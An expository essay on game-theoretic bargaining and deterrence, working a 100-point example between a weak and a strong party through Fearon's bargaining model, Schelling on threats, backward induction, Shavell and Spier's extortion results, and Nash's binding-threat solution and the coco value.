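# When a weaker party can deter a stronger one: threats, bargaining and surrender on terms

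## What a weaker party has to bargain with

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with how two sides divide something they both want, given what each can do to the other if they fail to agree. One of its standing problems is what a side that would certainly lose a fight can gain from its power to make victory less valuable to the winner. A small country facing a large army on its border may be in this position, and so may a besieged town that could still burn its own stores. The power to do damage might prevent the attack, or it might only secure a milder defeat. It might also achieve nothing, because the stronger side doesn't believe that anyone would use it.

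Most of the theory grew out of the study of war, especially nuclear deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations, because what one side can get depends on what the other chooses to do, and some outcomes are worse for both sides than others. He made an exception for wars of complete extermination, in which the two sides have no common interest.

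Suppose a weak party, W, holds a good worth 100 points to either itself or a strong party, S. S can take it for certain, but if W resists, the fighting does 30 points of damage to S and 10 to W. A fight therefore gives S 70 points and W −10. If they settle instead, W gets x points and S gets 100 − x. S does better than by fighting if x is less than 30, and W does better if x is more than −10. (A settlement below zero means that W gives up the good and also pays tribute.) Both sides prefer any settlement in that range to a fight, and the upper limit of 30 equals the damage W can do to S.

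### The bargaining range when one side cannot win

The example is a limiting case of what political scientists call the bargaining model of war, best known from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon asked why states fight when war costs both sides something, so that afterwards both can see they would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand. In the model, states A and B dispute something they can split in any proportion. A wins a war with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. If the whole prize is worth 1, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A will accept any share above p − a, and B will concede any share below p + b. The interval between these two values is the bargaining range, and its width is the combined cost of the war. In Fearon's own illustration, two players dividing $100 can each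 pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31–$69 to $69–$31.

Put S in A's place and set p to 1. S's share then runs from 70 to 110 points, and W's from 30 down to −10. (Strictly, the good runs out at 100, and the stretch beyond it exists only if W owns something else to hand over.)

Having no chance of victory weakens W's position in bargaining. If W had one chance in five of winning, a fight would be worth 50 to S and 10 to W, and W's share in a settlement would lie between 10 and 50. A chance of winning raises both ends of the range. W could get more, and it would be sure of at least 10 because it would rather fight than take less. The ability to do damage raises only the top. A party that can hurt but cannot win may get 30 points, nothing, or less than nothing, and none of these results leaves either side worse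 off than a fight would. Which result they reach depends on other things, such as which side can make a final offer and walk away.

W's own losses from resisting don't affect the cap. Even if W stood to lose 50 points instead of 10, S would still concede at most 30 to avoid resistance. A threat doesn't have to hurt its target more than its maker, though people often suppose it does. Schelling pointed out that a driver can threaten to smash another driver's old car with his own new one, and the threat may succeed if the other driver believes it. W's losses do affect whether S believes the threat.

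The 30 points can also change, because Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the stakes. A cost is large if the fighting is destructive or if the prize is small. Suppose S comes to value the good at only a quarter of what it did before. The same losses that used to count for 30 points, on a scale where the good is worth 100, now count for 120. W may well be able to stop S now, even if it has no new weapons and could never have stopped S when S cared more about the good.

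Two of the assumptions behind Fearon's result cause little trouble here. The sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, and they must not be fond of gambling. If S is certain to win and knows what it will lose by fighting, there is neither a dispute about the odds nor a gamble. The third assumption is that the sides can divide the good. If the good is a throne, W cannot keep 20 percent of it, and S prefers fighting for the whole, for a net gain of 70, to leaving it with W. Fearon thought such cases rarer than they seem, because the sides can add money, bring in other issues or draw lots (Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to allot construction contracts among families). Powell (2006) went further and argued that a bargaining range exists even when the good is indivisible. In the example, a draw giving W one chance in five of keeping the throne is worth 20 to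 W and 80 to S, which both prefer to a fight. But the lottery works only if S can be trusted to honour the result, because if W wins, S still faces the same weak opponent and can take the throne for a net gain of 70.

*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) describes how this model displaced an older view on which states fight whenever the prize is worth the losses. It also asks why, if one side will clearly win, the other doesn't capitulate at once and spare them both the losses of fighting. On the bargaining view, the weaker side should capitulate on some terms. Superior power gets S a better settlement, but it doesn't make war more or less likely. A fight between S and W is therefore a mistake if both sides know all the numbers and can keep their agreements.

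Fearon traced the causes of rational war to the two conditions in that sentence, and both put the weaker party at a disadvantage. W knows better than S how much damage it can do, and it gains by exaggerating, so S has good reason to discount what W says. W cannot always prove its claim by demonstration, because if it shows S where the explosives are, S can remove them. Lake and Wan make the same point about battle plans. Revealing them might persuade an enemy to concede, but the plans lose their advantage once the enemy has seen them.

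### Deterring the attack or surrendering on terms

The threshold for deterrence is 100 points of damage. Suppose W can do 120. S would still win, but it would end up at −20, compared with 0 for leaving W alone, so it has no reason to attack if it believes W will resist. If W can do only 30, S gets 70 by attacking and 0 by staying away, so even a threat of resistance that S fully believes will not deter it. The best result for a party below the threshold is surrender on terms. Here, W would give up the good without a fight and keep, or receive in return, something worth up to 30.

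The kind of damage W can do matters as well as the amount. If W can only destroy the disputed good, it can do at most 100 points of harm, because S would be left with nothing, as it would have been had it stayed at home. Leaving aside S's losses from the expedition itself, scorched earth can therefore bring W up to the threshold but not past it. To exceed the threshold, W must be able to damage something S values besides the disputed good.

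Nearly all later work on the subject depends on Schelling's distinction, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, between brute force and the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the opponent wants, as when an army occupies a province or keeps an invader out. The power to hurt works only indirectly, by making someone choose differently to avoid the pain, so it works best when held in reserve.

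Military force and the power to hurt also combine differently. Opposing armies can cancel each other, though W's army can't change the outcome against an opponent certain to win. S's power to hurt W doesn't reduce the 30 points of pain that W can inflict, although it may well affect whether W dares to inflict them. Schelling's example of a side that lacked force but had the power to hurt is the Jewish armed campaign in Palestine in the late 1940s, which could not expel the British but could cause enough pain and fear to influence their decisions. His example of a side with too little power to hurt is the Confederacy, which hoped to lay waste enough Union territory to negotiate its independence but never had the means.

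For most of history, a loser had little of this power because it had to defeat the enemy's army before it could reach the enemy's cities. Victorious armies could do as they liked to a population, and as Schelling notes, the defeated could not do the same to the victors. Nuclear weapons now let a state devastate a country whose forces it could never defeat. Terrorism and guerrilla war had already made something similar possible on a smaller scale. The standoff between S and W therefore presupposes some means of harm that works before the fight is over and doesn't depend on who wins.

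It also presupposes that S has something to lose and that W wants something more than S's suffering. If W wanted S's pain above all else, it would simply inflict it, and there would be nothing to negotiate. Coercion can work only where the party threatening harm would get little satisfaction from inflicting it compared with what the other side could concede.

### Threats, promises and who has to move

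A threat is a declared intention to harm the other side unless it complies, and a promise is an undertaking to benefit it if it does. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lectures, notes that a party loses something by making a threat if the threat fails, because only then must it carry the threat out, whereas it loses something by making a promise if the promise succeeds. If W threatens to resist, it loses 10 points if S attacks anyway and nothing if S stays away. If S offers to leave W with 20 points in exchange for surrender, S gives up those 20 points only if W accepts.

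Threats also differ in purpose. Deterrence persuades the other side not to act. Compellence, a term Schelling introduced in *The Art of Commitment*, persuades it to act or to stop something it is already doing. A deterrer can set a trip-wire and wait indefinitely for the opponent to make the first move. A compeller must set a deadline and usually has to act first. Slantchev illustrates the need for a deadline with Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis, who told the Soviets that he would wait for their answer until hell froze over. The Soviets needed just such a delay to finish installing the missiles. Compellence is also vaguer, since "go back" leaves open how far, while "stop where you are" is clear enough.

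A weak party mostly wants to deter, which is to its advantage, but bargaining over terms complicates this a little. If W wants to keep part of what it already holds, it is still only asking S to refrain, in this case from taking the last 20 points. If W wants something that only S can provide, such as an amnesty or a payment, it is asking S to act, and it has to say how much it wants and by when.

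### Working backwards through the game

Whether S should believe a threat depends on what W would do if S defied it. Game theorists work this out by listing the moves in order and reasoning backward from the last one. In the case where W can do 120 points of damage, S moves first and either leaves W alone or attacks. If S attacks, W either yields or resists.

| What happens | S gets | W gets |
|---|---|---|
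| S leaves W alone | 0 | 100 |
| S attacks and W yields | 100 | 0 |
| S attacks and W resists | −20 | −10 |

If S attacks, W gets 0 from yielding and −10 from resisting, so it yields. S can work this out in advance, so it expects 100 from attacking and 0 from staying away, and it attacks. Reasoning back from the last choice in this way is called backward induction. If S treated conquered people so badly that yielding was worth −40 to W, W would resist an attack. S would foresee a loss of 20 and leave W alone.

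In the table as it stands, another pair of plans also looks stable, in which S stays away and W intends to resist if attacked. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side could gain by changing only its own plan. S would lose 20 points by attacking, and W loses nothing by intending to resist, since it never has to do so. But if S did attack, W would not choose to resist. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter and rules out such empty threats, because it requires every player's choice to be the best one at every point the game could reach, including points that play never reaches. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium in the table is that S attacks and W yields. Quackenbush (2010), in *Deterrence theory*, analyses the same two-move game with a Challenger and a Defender, and gets the same result whenever the Defender would rather concede than fight.

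On this account, a threat is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out when defied, or could not avoid carrying it out. Quackenbush takes the first condition from the theorists Frank Zagare and Marc Kilgour, who hold that a threat is believable when it is rational to carry out. The ordinary weak party starts without a credible threat because it loses 10 more points by resisting than by yielding.

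### Ability, belief and the promise to stop

W must therefore be able to do the damage, and S must believe that it will. W can easily meet one of these conditions without the other. Schelling illustrates this with a character from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who makes bombs for anarchists. The London police leave him alone because he carries explosives in his jacket and keeps his hand on the detonator. He explains that the means to make himself deadly are by themselves "absolutely nothing in the way of protection". He is safe because the police believe he would use them.

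The weaker party must still be able to harm S after S's opening move. As Schelling remarks, two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, but only the slower one dies. A weapon that S can destroy or seize at the start of an attack does not make attacking any worse for S, and may even give S a reason to attack sooner.

S may only partly believe W's threat. If S puts the chance that W will resist at one in four, and is neutral about risk, it will count 120 points of damage as 30. That is far too little to deter S, though perhaps enough to make it offer terms. To deter S outright, W would have to be capable of more than 400 points of damage. In principle, W can make up for S's doubt by being able to do more damage, but only if this doesn't make the threat harder to believe.

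The third condition is that S must convince W that giving in will spare it something, because W will not give in otherwise. Schelling wrote that anyone who says "one more step and I shoot" must also convey the assurance "And if you stop I won't". Without that assurance, the threat offers no choice. Pauly (2025) argues in *The Art of Coercion* that the bargaining model has tended to take such assurances for granted, on the assumption that punishment uses up resources and nobody would carry it out after getting what they wanted. This reasoning is weaker when W complies by giving up its means of resistance, since S can then take the rest with little effort.

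Strength makes this condition harder to meet. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro gave a sample of Americans an imaginary dispute in which China made demands on the United States, and varied how powerful China was and whether it had shown restraint in the past. Greater power made China's threats more credible and its assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more credible. Respondents were more willing to accept the demands when they believed both the threats and the assurances. Leaders under attack may reason differently from citizens responding to a scenario. But the finding is consistent with a figure Pauly cites, that stronger states trying to compel weaker ones achieved their aims only 36 percent of the time. The figure is evidence that overwhelming strength isn't enough, though it doesn't by itself show that missing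 assurances were the cause.

Distrust of S also strengthens W's bargaining position, but only because W expects to suffer either way. In the table, W yields because it then loses only the good, whereas by resisting it would lose another 10 points. Suppose W expects S to inflict those 10 points whatever it does. Yielding is then worth −10 as well, and W no longer has any reason to spare S the damage. Cebul and colleagues give a similar explanation for some hopeless resistance, in which the target expects intolerable treatment whether or not it complies, so it holds on to what it has for as long as it can.

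## Why a threat that hurts its maker is hard to believe

Ellsberg observed in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he first gave in 1959, that threats are by nature somewhat implausible, because carrying one out usually hurts the threatener. This is true of W's threat. In the two-move game, S attacks once and W answers once. Shavell and Spier showed in *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (2002) that a longer contest wouldn't help W, even if it kept its explosives ready, repeated its demand every day and waited for S to lose patience.

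### A costly harm that can happen only once

In the model, neither the threatener nor the victim can make a binding commitment. The threatener cannot commit to doing the harm if the victim refuses to pay, or to refraining if the victim pays. It can do the harm only once.

The Helsinki lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* (2005) describe a game of this kind. In each period, the victim first chooses a payment, which may be zero. The threatener then either does the harm, which ends the game, or waits for the next period. The harm takes v points from the victim and gives the threatener b points, where b is smaller than v and may be negative. Both sides discount the future, so a point received next period is worth δ points now, where δ is less than 1.

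Suppose b is negative and the number of periods is fixed. In the last period, the threatener would lose by carrying out the harm, so it does nothing. The victim foresees this and pays nothing. In the second-to-last period, both sides know that no payment will follow whatever happens now, so again the threatener has no reason to act and the victim has no reason to pay. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first period.

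This argument starts from the last period, so it cannot be used if there isn't one, but a shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose the victim has just refused to pay. If the threatener does the harm, it gets b, which is less than zero, and the game ends. If it never does the harm, it gets at least zero, because the victim's payments cannot be negative. It therefore does not do the harm, and a victim who knows this never pays.

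This argument depends on the threatener being able to do the harm only once. A landlord who penalises one late payment may collect the next ten on time, so the penalty can be worth its cost. But a threatener that has used up its only means of harm can't enforce any later demands.

In the 100-point example, W is the threatener, b is −10 and v is 30. If W demands 20 points in exchange for not resisting and S attacks instead, W yields, just as in the two-move game. W would still yield even if it had repeated its demand for years beforehand.

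The proof does not depend on the size of v. A party able to do 1,000 points of damage gets as little as one able to do 30, if doing the damage leaves it even slightly worse off. Only the sign of b matters, so the result is rather sensitive to small changes in b around zero. A party that would lose half a point by resisting gets nothing, while one that would gain half a point is in a quite different position, though S could hardly tell them apart.

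### When carrying out the threat pays

If b is positive, the victim can be sure that the threatener will do the harm if it isn't paid. But the threatener may also do the harm after being paid. With a fixed number of periods, it will certainly do so in the last one, so the victim pays nothing then. The threatener therefore has no reason to wait for the last period. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so it does the harm at once.

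Shavell and Spier found that with an unlimited horizon, the victim can pay a little in every period while the threatener holds back, because doing the harm would end the payments. On the Helsinki slides, each payment can be anywhere from (1 − δ)b to (1 − δ)v, so the whole stream is worth between b and v. If b is 5, v is 30 and δ is 0.9, the victim pays between 0.5 and 3 points per period. Both sides keep to the arrangement because, after a shortfall, the threatener would expect no more payments and the victim would expect immediate harm. A settlement isn't guaranteed, since immediate harm without any payment is also an equilibrium.

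The lower limit is a little higher if the threatener can take a payment and do the harm in the same period. It then gives up only the later payments, which are worth 5 points only if each is at least 0.56. Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, finds a premium of this sort in a model of blackmail over secret information, where the blackmailer receives extra for keeping the secret after taking the money.

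In the standoff, S is the party that gains by carrying out its threat. If W would yield, attacking is worth 100 points to S, so only a tribute worth as much as the good itself would prevent an attack. If S were sure W would resist, attacking would be worth 70, so W could buy peace with a tribute worth 70 and keep 30. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), who extended Shavell and Spier's results to continuous time, note in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* that several medieval cities made annual payments to their stronger neighbours. A single payment usually fails because the aggressor can take it and attack the next day.

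They mention one exception, the legend that the citizens of Rome made their city less worth conquering by giving Attila all their gold. W could do something similar by ceding 70 points of the good itself. The remaining 30 points would be worth no more to S than the damage it would suffer in taking them, provided W kept its means of resistance and S still expected W to use them.

Schwarz and Sonin also found that if payments can change only gradually, the payer keeps the whole gain from peace. Suppose the payer lets the rate fall slightly below the agreed one. The aggressor does better to keep collecting than to attack, until the rate is so low that attacking is just as good. Its threat to attack at the first shortfall is therefore not credible, and the payer can pay that lowest rate from the start.

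### A party that would rather resist

The simplest exception to the baseline result occurs when W wants to resist. Suppose W values revenge at 15 points. W loses 10 points by resisting, so resisting leaves it with 5, while yielding still gives it 0. W now needs no commitment, because it would choose to resist once attacked.

How much W gets in a settlement depends on who proposes the terms. If S can make one final offer, it offers 5 and keeps 95, and W accepts because it cannot do better by fighting. If W can make the final demand, it asks for 30, which leaves S with the 70 it would get from a fight. The proposer may have to add a fraction of a point to break the tie. Making the last proposal is therefore worth 25 points, and the Helsinki slides say that a buyer and a seller would both like to be the one making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

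| Value W puts on revenge | What W gets by resisting | What W gets if S makes the final offer | What W gets if W makes the final demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 35 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| 45 | 35 | 35, by fighting | 35, by fighting |

Once revenge is worth more than 10 points to W, its best demand jumps from nothing to 30. If W can do 120 points of damage, the same small change in its preferences protects the entire good. If revenge is worth more than 40 points, no settlement is possible, because W wants more than S would give up to avoid the fight.

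The settlements in the table have a weakness that follows from Shavell and Spier's second result, because a vengeful W still wants revenge after S has paid. If S hands over 5 points and W keeps its explosives, W can gain another 5 by using them. S will therefore pay only if W gives up the explosives in exchange, or if S can pay in instalments.

*Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) models the desire for revenge as anger that depends on what a person expected, rather than as a fixed trait. In one of its games, the first player can share $20, keeping $7 and leaving $13 for the second, or can grab. If the first player grabs, the second can accept $3, leaving the first with $17, or punish, leaving both with nothing. A second player who cares only about money accepts the $3.

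In the model, frustration is the gap between what a player expected and the best result still available. The more frustrated a player is, the more it dislikes each dollar the other player receives. A second player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10, and punishes if its sensitivity to anger is above 3/170, or about 0.018. A second player who expected the grab is not frustrated and accepts.

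On this account, announcing a threat can be enough to make it credible. If the second player threatens to punish and thinks the first player believes it, the second player comes to expect the $13, and a grab then makes them angry enough to carry out the threat. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this in an experiment that let some second players send messages. Threats changed expectations, led to more punishment and deterred grabbing. But punishing cost these players less than $10, so the experiment doesn't show how much a garrison or a government would give up out of anger.

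This kind of anger also requires disappointment. If W can do only 30 points of damage, it has no reason to expect S to stay away, so the attack alone will not frustrate W. But W may be angry if it expected tolerable terms and S offers none.

### Nothing left to lose

An excessive demand can make W prefer to resist, just as expecting harsh treatment can. If S demands the good and 8 points of tribute, W gives in. If S demands the good and 12 points, W loses 12 by yielding and only 10 by resisting, so it resists. S ends up with 70 points when it could have had 108.

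A demand for W's destruction is the extreme case. If W will be destroyed whether or not it fights, it loses nothing by resisting, and the slightest wish for revenge or chance of survival is enough to make it fight. S's demand has then made W's threat to resist credible, which W could not have done by itself. Slantchev makes this point about massive nuclear attack, arguing that an opponent who stands to lose everything will fight back as hard as it can. He cites Xenophon, who observed during a Greek army's march across Persia that one should leave an enemy a way out, because the enemy will take it when the battle becomes hard. He also notes that in the *Iliad* the Trojans repeatedly tried to burn the ships in which the Greeks could have gone home.

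W's gain from this is limited. If S understands the problem and can make a believable offer of milder treatment, it only needs to reduce its demand until W barely prefers to yield. W then survives, but it gets no share of the good and loses up to 10 points beyond that. And if S values W's destruction for its own sake by more than the damage W can do, S will accept the damage and go ahead.

### Zagare and Kilgour on credible and capable threats

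Zagare and Kilgour based a general theory of deterrence on whether each side prefers fighting to backing down. In the model in *Asymmetric Deterrence* (1993), a challenger faces a defender, and each knows its own preference but is uncertain about the other's. *Perfect Deterrence* (2000) extended the approach to conflicts of all kinds, including those between nuclear powers, small states and even individuals. The book's title comes from the game theorist Reinhard Selten's perfectness criterion, which underlies subgame-perfect equilibrium.

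Zagare and Kilgour object that earlier deterrence theory assumes players who are rational when others deter them and irrational when they deter others. *Double deterrence* (Zagare 2023) quotes the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote that for the sake of deterrence the enemy "must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". Zagare and Kilgour want the same standard of rationality to apply before and after the attack, so they require that the maker of a credible threat prefer carrying it out to conceding. They call a threat capable if its target prefers the status quo to conflict. By this definition, W's threat of 30 points of damage is not capable, even though the damage hurts S.

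Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* illustrates the definitions with a game of three moves. The challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender concedes or resists. If the defender resists, the challenger either backs down or holds firm, and holding firm means conflict. Here S is the challenger and W is the defender.

If W can do 30 points of damage, S will hold firm, because ending up with 70 is better than backing down and getting nothing. An ordinary W foresees this and concedes, while a vengeful W resists and the two sides fight. Deterrence fails either way, so even a credible threat deters only if it is also capable.

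If W can do 120 points of damage, S would lose 20 by holding firm, so it would back down. W would therefore resist a demand, even though it would rather concede than fight. S foresees this and makes no demand. Deterrence succeeds here without a credible threat, and Zagare concludes that credibility is not necessary either.

Yet in the two-move game, the same S attacked the same W and took everything. The results differ because in Zagare's game W cannot change its mind after S holds firm. If W had one more chance to concede, it would do so. S would expect this and hold firm, and W would lose the good. Deterrence in this case thus depends on a small commitment built into the order of moves.

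The theory therefore gives an ordinary W no new reason to fight. It does, however, draw attention to how much S wants to change the status quo. Zagare cites Robert Jervis's complaint that theories based on the balance of power and the cost of war cannot explain why the United States has not conquered Canada in the past hundred years. A strong state that is content with the status quo may leave a weak neighbour alone even if that neighbour has no threat to make.

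### Whether the threat must hurt the target more

Schelling's example of the two cars suggested that a threat need not hurt its target more than its maker. But *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists three rough conditions for extortion to work well, and one is that the threat must hurt the target much more than the maker.

Slantchev gives a counterexample based on a simplified Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States would lose 10 points in a war and the Soviet Union only 5. The United States has imposed a blockade. If the Soviets respect it, the United States gains 2 and they lose 2. If they run it, the United States must either fight or back down, and if it backs down, it loses 15 and the Soviets gain 5. It would rather lose 10 than 15, so it would fight. The Soviets would therefore lose 5 by running the blockade and only 2 by respecting it, so they respect it. The Americans would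 lose twice as much in a war as the Soviets, but this doesn't affect the Soviets' choice.

By contrast, the ordinary W's threat isn't credible, even though carrying it out would hurt S three times as much as it would hurt W.

### Assumptions behind the baseline result

The conclusion that the ordinary W gets nothing rests on several assumptions, and a real standoff may not meet all of them. W has no way to bind itself, so it can reconsider after S attacks. If W decides to inflict the harm, the harm is certain to follow, so W cannot threaten merely to raise the risk of disaster. The harm also comes all at once, whereas Schwarz and Sonin show that a threatener who can divide it into small repeated doses may extract payments even if each dose hurts the threatener too. S knows W's preferences exactly, so W cannot benefit from S suspecting that it might be vengeful. Under that assumption, even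 facing a long series of opponents would not help W, a result known as the chain-store paradox. Finally, W always chooses what is best from that moment on, even if it would have done better by adopting a policy of resistance beforehand and keeping to it.

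## What a binding threat is worth

An ordinary W gets nothing in the two-move game because it can still change its mind after S attacks. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), the mathematician John Nash analysed bargaining between two sides that cannot change their minds. He had earlier worked out how two sides would divide the gains from an agreement when the result of failing to agree is fixed. In the 1953 theory, the two sides determine that result themselves. Each commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and must then do it even if it would rather not. Nash assumed that these threats are binding, whether through a law, a machine or some other means, and that any agreement the two sides reach is enforceable.

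### Threats first, then demands

In the first stage of the game, each side independently chooses its threat. Together, the threats determine the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails. In the second stage, knowing both threats, each side demands a payoff for itself. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both sides carry out their threats.

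The second stage has too many equilibria. If 100 points are available, it is an equilibrium for S to demand 83 and W to demand 17, because neither can do better given what it expects the other to demand. The same is true of any other split that both sides prefer to disagreement. Nash solved this by making the limit on what the two sides can have between them slightly uncertain, then asking which equilibrium survives as that uncertainty shrinks to nothing.

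When the limit is blurred, a side that asks for one more point gains it if the demands still fit. If they don't, it loses everything it stood to gain from agreeing. An extra point adds the same risk of failure whichever side asks for it, so the side with more to lose has more reason to ask for less. The demands settle where both sides gain the same amount over the disagreement point. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) restates the test in modern terms, describing Nash's solution as the only equilibrium that always has another equilibrium nearby when the game changes slightly.

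The two sides split the gain from agreement equally when payoffs are transferable, meaning that one side can hand points to the other without loss, like money. Let σ be the largest total payoff the two sides can reach together, and suppose their threats would leave S with s points and W with w. Agreement adds σ − s − w points, and each side gets half of them, so S ends up with (σ + s − w)/2 and W with (σ − s + w)/2. If payoffs aren't transferable, the solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

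Only the difference s − w matters. S chooses its threat to make the difference as large as possible, and W chooses its own to make it as small as possible. They are playing a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. Every such game has a value, which S can guarantee itself on average and W can hold S down to. Call this value δ, which here has nothing to do with discounting. Then:

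- S gets (σ + δ)/2.
- W gets (σ − δ)/2.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, credit this version to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley.

### The 100-point example with binding threats

In the example σ is 100, because one side or the other can enjoy the whole good if nobody fights.

| What the two sides threaten | S gets | W gets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S will leave W alone | 0 | 100 | −100 |
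| S will attack and W will yield | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| S will attack and W will resist | 70 | −10 | 80 |

S threatens to attack, since the difference is then at least 80. W threatens to resist, since that makes the difference 80 rather than 100. So δ is 80, S gets 90, and W gets 10, which is the midpoint of W's bargaining range of −10 to 30.

W's 10 points are also half the gap between the 30 points S would lose if W resisted and the 10 W would lose. Suppose W acquires another weapon, and S would lose 60 points and W 20 if W used it. The ratio of S's loss to W's is still three to one, but the gap is now 40, so W's share rises to 20. If W could use both weapons in the same fight, the gaps would add up and W would get 30. A weapon that makes each side lose 30 points is worth nothing to W by itself, although it hurts S as much as W's original means of resistance. Threatening to use it lowers both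 sides' disagreement payoffs equally, so W gets no more than it would by threatening to yield.

In this game, then, a threat is worth something only if it hurts its target more than its maker. Schelling's driver with the new car seemed to show the opposite because the driver, in effect, makes a final demand, while in Nash's game neither side can. If W could bind itself to resist and then make a final demand, it could ask for 30 points however much resistance would hurt it.

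S can bind itself too, and this matters most when W is well armed. In the two-move game, a W that could do 120 points of damage kept the whole good if it was sure to resist. In Nash's game, S can commit itself to attacking anyway. The disagreement point is then −20 for S and −10 for W, and W gets only 55 points. To keep all 100, W would have to be able to do 210 points of damage while still losing 10 points itself. Above that level, S would do better to threaten nothing. An ordinary W still gains when all threats bind, but it would gain far more if it alone could make binding threats.

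### Threats by and against groups

Kohlberg and Neyman extend the solution to any number of players. They define a group's threat power as the largest margin by which its members, acting together, can be sure of beating all the other players combined against them. In *Games of Threats* (2018), they call any assignment of threat powers to groups a "game of threats" if each group's power is minus that of the players outside it.

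Their new axiom, balanced threats, is that if every group has zero threat power, including the group of all players, then every player's position is worth zero. They combine it with four older axioms:

- The players together receive the largest total they could produce.
- Players in identical positions receive the same amount.
- A player who affects nobody's payoff, and whose own payoff is always zero, receives zero.
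- If the same players play two unrelated games, each position is worth the sum of what it is worth in the two.

Only one way of valuing positions satisfies all five. It averages the threat powers of the groups of each size that include the player, then averages the results over all sizes. W belongs to one group of size one, with a threat power of −80, and one group of size two, with a threat power of 100. The average is 10, as before.

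Shapley had earlier valued positions by what each group can guarantee itself. In the example, S can guarantee itself 70 points and W nothing, so Shapley's method gives W 15 points, half the damage it can do. The method ignores how much resisting would hurt W because, as Kohlberg and Neyman explain, it lets a player use one strategy to protect itself and a different one to hurt the opponent.

One application is to corruption, where an official can approve or block projects worth one point each to a large number of people. Take a group of the official and a fraction x of the people. If the official approves the projects, the group's gain minus everyone else's is 2x − 1 as a share of total output, which is negative when x is below one half. If the official blocks them, nobody gets anything and the difference is zero. The group's threat power is therefore zero up to x = ½ and 2x − 1 beyond it.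 The average over all x is one quarter, so the official's position is worth 25 percent of what everyone else produces. If the projects need the approval of two officials, the two together can expect about 42 percent. If either official's approval is enough, their joint share drops to one twelfth.

The official in this example loses nothing by blocking projects. In an earlier working paper, *Cooperative Strategic Games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2017) suppose that an official who blocks projects for no valid reason risks punishment, with an expected loss equal to a fraction c of the lost output. The value of the position is then multiplied by (1 − c)². If c is one half, the official gets about 6 percent of output instead of 25. Against a single opponent the reduction is smaller, because the factor is 1 − c. W's losses are a third of the damage it does, so it gets two thirds of the 15 points it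 would get if it could resist without loss.

### The coco value and private information

Kalai and Kalai, in *Cooperation in Two Person Games Revisited*, discovered the two-player formula independently. They call the result the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value, because they split the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, each side receives half of their combined payoff. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. For S and W, the cooperative part is worth 50 points each, and in the competitive part S wins 40 points from W.

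They also found that, for two players with transferable payoffs and full information, all the major solutions based on variable threats coincide, including those of Nash, John Harsanyi, Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten. This agreement is some reason to take the 90–10 split seriously, but it isn't evidence that the threats bind, which all the solutions assume.

*Cooperation and Competition in Strategic Games with Private Information* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) extended the solution to players who know different things. Suppose W's explosives are equally likely to do 60 points of damage or none, and using them lowers W's own payoff by 10 points either way. If neither side knows whether they work, the expected damage is 30 and W's position is worth 10, as before. If only W knows, it can commit to resisting when they work and yielding when they don't. The difference between the payoffs is then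 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, so δ is 75 and W's position is worth 12.5 on average, a gain of 2.5 points from its private knowledge.

A weaker party whose explosives don't work still has a reason to claim that they do. Kalai and Kalai describe mechanisms that achieve the largest possible total payoff while giving no player a reason to misreport. But their players can make binding agreements with side payments, which the states in Fearon's account often can't.

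*Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to games that move from one state to another, with learning software agents in mind. A siege would be such a game, since the defenders' stores run down. One of the paper's methods measures threat power over the whole future. The other applies the one-shot formula in each state, including the value of the next state. The two methods always give the same result for two players but may give different results for three or more.

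### Paying to avert what nobody would do

All these values depend on enforcement, because an ordinary W that S attacked would still rather yield than carry out its threat.

A small game in Kohlberg and Neyman shows how far binding threats can move the result away from equilibrium. Player 1 either cooperates or wrecks everything, which leaves both players with nothing. If player 1 cooperates, player 2 chooses between 1 point for player 1 and 5 for itself, or 2 for player 1 and 4 for itself. Without binding threats, player 1 cooperates, because even 1 point is better than none, and player 2 takes 5. With binding threats, player 1 can commit to wrecking everything if they fail to agree, which it would never choose to do otherwise. The disagreement point is then zero for both, and they split the largest total, 6, equally. Each gets 3, which is 2 fewer than player 2 gets without binding threats.

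S is in a similar position. It takes the whole good in the subgame-perfect equilibrium of the two-move game, whereas Nash's solution gives it 90 points, or 45 if W can do 120 points of damage. The solution never gives a player less than it could guarantee itself, but this protects S little, because S can guarantee itself only 70 points in the original example and nothing in the 120-point case.

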